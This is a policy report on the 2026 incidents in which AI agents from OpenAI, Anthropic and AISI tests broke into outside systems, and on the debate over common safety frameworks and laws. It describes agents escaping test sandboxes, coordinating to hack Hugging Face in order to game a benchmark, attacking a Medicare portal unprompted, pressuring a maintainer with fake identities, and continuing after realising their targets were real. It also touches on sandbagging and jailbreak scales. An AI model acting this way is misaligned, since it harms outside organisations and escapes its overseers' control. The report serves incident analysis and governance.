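# Common safety and security standards for frontier AI developers: the debate after the security incidents of 2026

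## The incidents of 2026 and the terms of the debate

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company has mostly written its own rules for testing and securing these models. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, running code and using other software) entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission, in most cases while their developers were testing them. Scientists, companies, legislators and governments have since called for common safety and security standards. They disagree about what the standards should contain, who should write them and whether anybody should be able to enforce them.

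All sides argue from the same few incidents, which are less alike than they look in summary. In some, the agent had instructions to break into something, but in one it had no such instructions. One victim caught the intruder within days, while others learned of the intrusion months later from the company responsible.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had found an intruder in part of its production infrastructure earlier that week. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents, and the company could not tell which model powered it. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and datasets, and reported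 the intrusion to law enforcement.

Five days later OpenAI identified itself as the source. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents ran on a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can break into software, which the company ran with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they gained both. On 9 July an agent broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud provider, and kept a foothold there. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount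 of private data and collected credentials for the company's messaging platform.

As far as OpenAI could reconstruct, the agents broke in to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they carried on because the test's public documentation described a grader that also checks how a model found the answer. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

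*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises by three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI asked them to analyse only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the preceding two months and the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

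Those two months bear on the recurring question of when the developer can be said to have known. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

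OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI made the connection the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in its investigation and Hugging Face replied that it already had. KQED notes that Hugging Face had by then stopped the intrusion on its own.

### The Medicare statistics portal

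OpenAI then searched its records for other cases and found one in Australia that predated the Hugging Face breach. On 18 June, US time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching public spending on medicine. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme.

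The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The company told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent had taken aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. The government also looked at three other websites that OpenAI's models might have interacted with, and Marles said the access there appeared normal and involved only public information.

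The incident did little harm and became prominent because of the delays in reporting it. OpenAI's security team had a record of it by 12 August. On 10 September, Australian time, the team emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, he complained of OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had detected nothing, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

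### Anthropic, AISI and Google

OpenAI's admission of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, starting on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that Anthropic found six test runs out of 141,006 in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

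Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software registry for about an hour, during which 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped once it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs and continued.

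Anthropic classes these events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the fit between what a model does and what its makers intend. The false instruction about internet access supports that reading. The behaviour of Opus 4.7 counts against it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of what it wants from a model. A developer also has an interest in the milder label. METR's independent review was still under discussion at the time of publication.

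The next case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities before and after their release. Between 25 and 28 July, it had agents from seven models attempt a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

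Unlike in the earlier cases, no agent escaped from anything, a difference that the cybersecurity publication CyberScoop singled out and AISI also stresses. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do at full strength. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need this instruction. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security of its test environment. On 12 October it set out its view of the technical practices that frontier AI organisations most urgently need, and on 23 October it published an analysis of Mythos 5's conduct.

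Two further events are thinly documented. According to the software vendor Hexnode, OpenAI disclosed on the same day as AISI that a misconfigured environment had let one of its models exploit a real website during a separate test. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to a brief passage in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Medicare breach from the Ukrainian regional site bzh.life. Even if the passage is accurate, it does not say when Google knew or whether it told the three companies, so the case supports few conclusions.

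### How long everyone took

| Incident (2026) | Date of event | Date the developer or tester knew | Date of disclosure | Who was affected | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July; an internal team saw related activity in late May | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face; a customer of Modal | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents |
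| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 24 September (Australian government) | Services Australia | OpenAI, reviewing past runs |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Three organisations, unnamed | Anthropic, reviewing past runs |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 5 August | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users | AISI's security team |
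| Google's Gemini | May | Not stated | Not stated | Three companies | Not stated |

OpenAI emailed Canberra 83 days after the Medicare breach, counted in Australian time. The dates usually given, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart because they come from different time zones. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, and at least 29 more passed before it sent the email. The Australian government told the public 14 days after that, 97 days after the breach.

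Slow detection and slow disclosure need different remedies. Detection depends on better monitoring, since a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed, however strict the deadline. If a company notices a breach and stays silent for a month, it needs a reporting deadline or a reason to take an existing one seriously. Anthropic's delay was mostly in detection. Its earliest incident went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days, depending on when in April it occurred. Within three days of identifying all three incidents, Anthropic had told its partner and begun notifying the three organisations, and it published after six days. AISI noticed its incident within three days of the first action and went public at most eight days later. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the intrusion nine days after it began, but the public admission came about eight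 weeks after staff first saw agents on the internet at the end of May.

The table also shows that developers found breaches that the affected organisations had missed. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Without the developers' own searches, those breaches might never have been discovered. A disclosure prompted these searches. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. One published incident thus led to the discovery of at least four others. This is a stronger argument for sharing information about incidents than any general appeal to openness, and it holds even if the incidents did little damage.

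### Frameworks, standards and laws

Every proposal refers to three kinds of document, but writers on the subject use the terms loosely. One is the *safety and security framework*, in which a developer states which dangers it tests for, at what level of danger it acts, and which safeguards it then applies. The central part of a framework is the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI used such a threshold in 2026, when it paused some work on its Astra model after tests suggested that the model could reach a level of cyber ability that the company calls critical, as the trade publication ITWeb reported. OpenAI holds that a model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

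A *technical standard* is an agreed, written specification of a practice or a test. It is usually far more detailed than a framework and is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A *law* binds whether or not the developer agrees, and a public authority or a court can act on a breach.

The Anthropic incidents illustrate the different roles of frameworks, standards and laws. In a framework, a developer might promise to run dangerous tests in sealed environments. That promise alone leaves room for the kind of misunderstanding that arose between Anthropic and Irregular, where each side could think that the environment was closed. A standard would define "sealed" and specify how to check it, for instance by trying every path to the internet before a test begins, which Anthropic now lists among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Developers would be free to ignore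 the standard without a law, which might require them to meet it or to have an outside body confirm that they do.

Laws that do not mention AI can still apply to AI developers. On 3 August, 15 US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records on Hugging Face and wrote that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena on 20 August, and California's followed on 30 September. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, the legal scholar Dempsey lists these steps as part of what he calls a whirlwind of policy activity, much of which he suspects is churn. An investigation under a general statute can establish after the fact that a company did wrong, but it gives other companies little guidance on how to run a test.

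### Common is one question, compulsory another

People who ask for "standards" often want all developers to follow the same rules and to be required to do so. A rule can meet one of these demands without the other. A city could require every restaurant to publish its own hygiene policy, which would be compulsory but not common. Restaurants could also agree on one hygiene code that nobody enforces. Standards for frontier AI could be common, compulsory, both or neither, and three of these four combinations exist.

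| | Each developer has its own rules | All developers have the same rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Company policies | The ten practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 |
| **Compulsory** | California's duty to publish one's own framework | A binding common scale of dangers and safeguards |

Company policies are the oldest arrangement, and a developer can change its own whenever it likes. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies, was warning at the time of the Hugging Face breach that many of them were quietly retreating from earlier commitments. The ten practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency describe how to prepare for, detect and handle incidents when training or testing agents. They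 are the same for every developer, but voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a framework but lets each one decide most of its contents. A binding common scale would set in law, for every developer, which levels of dangerous ability count and which safeguards each level requires.

Separating the questions makes it easier to see what each argument supports. Arthur Goldstuck, the head of a South African research firm, told ITWeb that companies policing themselves are the wolf guarding the henhouse, and that only penalties such as jail will work. His argument supports compulsion, but it is compatible with letting each company write its own rules, as long as someone else can punish breaches. The confusion between Anthropic and Irregular supports a shared specification, and a voluntary one might have been enough, since neither firm wanted the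 connection open. The 29-day gap between OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach and its email mainly supports a compulsory deadline. OpenAI had the information and knew whom it concerned, so a common vocabulary would not have made it send the email sooner.

The categories in the table are not sharply separated. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing about the ten practices in the National Law Review, stress that the agencies' document is voluntary but predict that courts will use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. They also expect its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If they are right, a voluntary text can gradually become compulsory without any legislature voting on it. It is much harder to say whether that would happen quickly enough, or evenly across developers.

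### What counts as a control incident

Sources disagree on how many incidents there have been. ITWeb cites a database in Vienna with 30 cases since 2022, including deleted files and unauthorised payments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens across all the major developers by the summer. Dempsey mentions an account that puts the number in the tens of thousands. Sources whose figures differ by a factor of a thousand cannot be counting the same thing, and no rule about preventing or reporting incidents can work until people agree on what an incident is.

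The ten US practices contain the first official attempt to define a control incident. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI because President Trump ordered the government to change the term. According to the National Law Review's account of the definition, an *SI control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and they serve either to set the limits of the agent's task or to maintain human oversight. A *near miss* is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

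The agencies distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, which existing US law defines as an event that harms or endangers an information system or its data. One event can be both. The Hugging Face breach was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a machine it was not meant to move, may cause a control incident without harming any computer system.

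The word "uninstructed" in the agencies' definition is meant to isolate cases in which the agent departed from its mandate by itself. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, which security researchers call prompt injection, the agent has done something its operator never wanted. But because the agent followed an instruction, the event counts under the definition as an ordinary attack with an AI system as the tool.

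The Medicare breach easily fits the definition of a control incident. OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending, and nobody had directed the agent to break into a server. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify, because breaking into a system was the assignment and the instructions set no limits on where to look. One could argue that Claude followed its instructions and that the people who left the connection open were at fault. The word "implicit" in the definition supports counting these cases, because a test presented as a simulation implies that real companies are out of bounds, and Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. AISI's case depends on the same word, since the institute had permitted internet access and had not forbidden the agents to approach strangers. If implicit limits did not count, an operator could keep incidents from being classed as control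 incidents by writing vaguer instructions.

It is not obvious how the definition applies to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI found that its agents adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Considered alone, the hesitant agent had an instruction from its peer, and if that peer counts as an adversarial source, the definition excludes the hesitant agent's action. The phrase "one or more agents" suggests considering the group as a whole, and nobody outside the group had instructed it. That seems the sensible reading, though an investigator who examines one agent's log at a time could miss it.

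The definition would have made the most difference before any outsider was involved. On 26 May, an OpenAI agent reached the internet against the company's restrictions, compromising a control that marked the limits of its task. On a natural reading of the definition, this was already a control incident, or at least a near miss, 46 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

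## How developers' own frameworks differ, and what a common one would fix

OpenAI published its first safety and security framework more than two years before one of its agents reached the internet in May 2026. Anthropic also had a framework when Claude entered the systems of three organisations. Neither company had set a threshold for an agent that breaks into outsiders' systems during testing. Each developer chooses which dangers its framework covers, and two developers that cover the same danger often describe it in ways that are hard to compare.

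### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow the same sequence, judging by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve of them. The developer names a danger, such as a cyber attack on a power grid, and works out how a model could contribute to it. It then uses this account, called a threat model, to derive a capability threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, traces the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

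The developer then tests its models for those abilities. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak test makes a dangerous model look harmless. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, while others guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Finally, somebody in the company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. In one framework that METR (2025) hosts, the developer repeats these last steps, adding safeguards against any risk it finds unacceptable and then assessing that risk again.

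### Three frameworks on cyber attack

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release and suitable security controls during development. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

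Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition includes neither the strength of the target's defences nor how much a human has to do. Two assessors who agree about everything a model can do could still disagree about whether it has reached this threshold.

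Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. In 2025 the company listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation and left the threshold to a later version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. Anthropic addresses cyber attack through other measures, which the main policy does not describe. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published to meet California's law, has a tiered system that includes cyber offence. For its Fable 5 model, the company sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and handles each group differently, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

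The companies also differ in who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway. Outside reviewers may publish criticism, but they cannot stop the company from going ahead.

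At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. The advisory group "may" review them, but it is unclear which ones it has to see.

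| | OpenAI (Version 2) | Google DeepMind (Version 3.0) | Anthropic (Version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber threshold** | Two: High and Critical | One: added expected harm at severe scale | None in the main policy |
| **What follows** | High: safeguards before release, security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release and development | Nothing under the main policy |
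| **Who decides** | OpenAI, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | Google DeepMind, with a promise of internal and external oversight | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Who may change the rule** | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the trust |

Other developers set their thresholds differently. A model crosses Amazon's if it lets a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Meta compares the model with human experts, and one of its scenarios involves flaws that an expert team would take a month or more to find. Magic, which builds coding models, looks for a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. A model that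 helped moderately skilled people a lot but experts only a little could therefore cross Amazon's threshold and stay below Magic's.

OpenAI had come close to describing the Hugging Face breach in advance. Version 2 of its framework covers long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction. But it lists this as a research category, which needs further study and does not yet trigger safeguards. The same list includes the ability and tendency to undermine safeguards, including by deception.

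The Critical level, an actual threshold, had more effect. It led OpenAI to pause Astra until it could move the work to a more secure environment. OpenAI also began looking at how to change the framework itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

### What twelve frameworks have in common

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR had found twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve contain safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for revising the document. Eleven contain measures to protect model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests,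 and without this, tests can fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Developers therefore agree most on what happens at release and on preventing theft. But the 2026 incidents happened during tests and internal work, and no weights were stolen. Security measures that prevent the theft of a model do not necessarily stop the model from reaching outside systems.

METR counts whether each framework contains an element, which can make the frameworks look more alike than they are. For instance, xAI counts as having a threshold because it accepts a model for release if the model lies in fewer than half the cases on a particular honesty test. OpenAI counts as having one because it has written descriptions of dangerous abilities. A developer could meet either threshold without knowing whether it met the other. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Biological weapons, cyber attack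 and automated AI research are the most common, but NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination, and Google DeepMind includes large-scale manipulation.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Less than three months after METR listed Anthropic among the eight developers with conditions for halting development, Anthropic rewrote its conditions. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began with a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without sufficient protection.

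Anthropic's policy rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic now recommends the industry-wide measures but does not promise to take them alone. Its reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

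Anthropic's policy still promises a delay in two scenarios. Both involve what Anthropic calls a highly capable model, one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The policy no longer requires a pause in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

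The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in April 2026 that Anthropic, by rewriting its policy, had broken promises that others had relied on and made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He credited the company with admitting the change before it had to act on it. In a second post, he described the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. Holden Karnofsky advocated the rewrite and, by Mowshowitz's account, thinks that the specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

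There is some evidence for Karnofsky's view. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, and it needed only moderate confidence to set the goal. A promise to stop is different because the company would have to keep it when it least wanted to.

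The policy's history supports one of Mowshowitz's points, that the rules change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new definitions for two thresholds since the previous report. Anthropic (2026) records on its updates page that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension may have been sensible, but an outside authority would at least have asked for the reasons before agreeing to it.

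Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves room for interpretation. The company considers it met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace, so that one year brings as much as two would have before, and automation is a plausible main cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Neither obliges Anthropic to delay anything, because under the policy any such obligation also depends on its competitors.

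Even so, Anthropic voluntarily postponed its next model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), which also reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, might extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. OpenAI has similarly held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers therefore sometimes pause without having promised to, and sometimes drop a promise before they have to keep it. The firmest requirements in Anthropic's rewritten policy are procedural. The company must publish each new version and record what changed, so outsiders can see changes to the policy but cannot prevent them.

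### What could be made common

Vocabulary would be the easiest thing to standardize. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all call their highest level "critical", but they mean different things by it. Meta requires development to stop if a model reaches the critical level and cannot be made safer, while OpenAI allows development to continue under safeguards. Microsoft's definition for cyber attack includes a model that gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, a criterion OpenAI's definition lacks. Developers would give up little by agreeing on common definitions, and regulators could then compare reports from different companies.

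Developers' thresholds differ more than their lists of dangers. Most developers worry about the same three dangers, so they could agree on a common list. A common threshold is harder because they would first have to agree whether to measure the attacker's skill, the target's defences, the cost of an attack or the harm that results. Each measure suits a different policy. Attacker skill matters for deciding who may use a model, while the degree of human involvement matters more for deciding where to run it. OpenAI's Critical level would be a better starting point than Google DeepMind's expected harm, because it at least specifies an ability that a tester could look for.

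Developers probably differ most in how they test their models. Anthropic writes that it cannot currently specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what a good assessment is. In 2024 it acknowledged that some of its own tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. If one company used these techniques and another did not, they could test the same model and place it on opposite sides of the same threshold.

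Work on a common measure has advanced most for safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and developers need to know how serious each one is. When Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, it noted that no agreed one existed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published its own. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a scale that gives cyber jailbreaks four scores, each from zero to three, for how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack this gain covers, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain in ability limits the overall rating, since a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools is of little use to an attacker. A gain of three means that the model performs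 about as well as one without safeguards.

The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. The scale compares each jailbreak with the tools already available, so a jailbreak that scores zero in 2028 could have scored three in 2026. That suits a team deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the scale would be a poor measure of whether the danger is growing. It also covers only cases where people trick a model into misbehaving, and the agents at Hugging Face misbehaved without being tricked.

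Every framework that METR compared includes some form of accountability, but outsiders can't learn from that alone when reports will appear or what they will contain. Anthropic is more specific. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an additional analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. To create a common format, developers would need to agree on little more than headings and deadlines. The format would also expose differences in testing that shared vocabulary alone could hide.

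### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would put all developers on one hazard scale, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Both systems link each level of danger to a set of precautions, so laboratories and plants do not have to invent their own. But they assign the levels differently, and the difference matters for AI.

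Biosafety levels run from one to four, and each level adds precautions to those below it. At level 1, laboratories handle microbes that are not known to make healthy adults ill, and staff can work at an open bench. At level 4, they handle deadly agents that can spread through the air and often have no treatment, and staff work in an isolated area with sealed cabinets or full-body suits that have their own air supply. The level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. Growing a microbe in large quantities, or using a method that sprays droplets into the air, can call for stricter precautions.

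The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by the harm an uncontrolled release could cause. Category 1 covers significant harm beyond the site, category 2 significant harm on the site, and category 3 harm in the immediate area. For many facilities, the operator can find the category by comparing the amount of each radioactive substance with a published table. The operator must then analyse what could go wrong, in more depth for greater hazards, and the department must approve the analysis.

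In both systems, people usually know what they are dealing with before they start. An operator can weigh plutonium, and a laboratory can normally identify the microbe in its freezer. But a developer discovers a model's abilities during and after training, and may miss some of them. Astra, for example, already existed when OpenAI tested it. A scale that assigned precautions only after such a test would assign none for the first days or weeks of a model's existence, when the developer knows least about it.

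Biologists face a milder version of the same problem. A laboratory may receive an unidentified sample, or an experiment may make a microbe more dangerous. The laboratory then chooses precautions for what it might plausibly have, and can relax them once it knows more. A developer could similarly assign a provisional level before training, based on the planned computing power and the previous model's abilities. Anthropic took a step in this direction in its November filing, when it declared a threshold met on the basis of expected models.

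How well such forecasts would work is uncertain. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in scale to become dangerous. By 2024 the company had concluded that its methods could not predict this with confidence. A provisional level would therefore have to err on the high side, and developers would take precautions that some models turned out not to need.

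AI models also differ from plutonium because they may behave differently when tested. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among its research categories. If a model can influence its own classification, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a low reading on a radiation counter, so a common scale would need rules about how much a good result can prove.

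Anthropic has already tried to adapt biosafety levels to AI. It loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 policy on them and listed the controls each level required. It still uses the levels to describe its present safeguards, but for future models it has abandoned the lists as "overly rigid" and asks for a convincing argument that the risk is low. This is a serious objection to any scale with fixed precautions, because Anthropic has tried one. The objection is weaker against a common scale, because one of Anthropic's main reasons for the rewrite was that it could not bind itself alone. In the new policy it also writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. A scale that applied to everyone would mean that no developer had to bind itself alone, but nobody yet knows exactly which controls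 a much more capable model will need.

The more useful lesson from biosafety is its attention to procedure. A model answering one user's questions poses a different hazard from 1,200 copies of it running with reduced safeguards and attacking software. A scale could therefore classify the whole activity, including the number of agents, their tools, their access and any disabled safeguards. It would have to give less weight to the task itself, because a scale based on purpose would have placed the research behind the Medicare breach at the lowest level.

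## Frameworks that the law already requires or soon may

Legislators have mostly required developers to have the safety and security frameworks they were already writing, and no law in force classifies frontier models on a common hazard scale. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine schemes up to June 2026: six US state bills, the EU's code of practice, the promises companies made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety and security framework, assess their models' risks, reduce those risks and publish the framework, sometimes in redacted form.

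The duties these laws share are good evidence of what developers will accept, but weak evidence that many legislatures separately judged them sufficient. According to CSIS, the state bills that went well beyond company practice failed, and the more modest ones that mirrored it became law. The same few companies, and several of the same academics, also advised lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic.

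### What the EU's AI Act and its Code demand

The EU's AI Act, agreed in 2024, sets duties according to how much computation went into training a model. Providers of any general-purpose model trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations must document it and have a copyright policy. From 10²⁵ operations, the Act treats a model as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, can put a model below this threshold in the same class. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about 18 models above the 10²⁵ threshold in May 2026.

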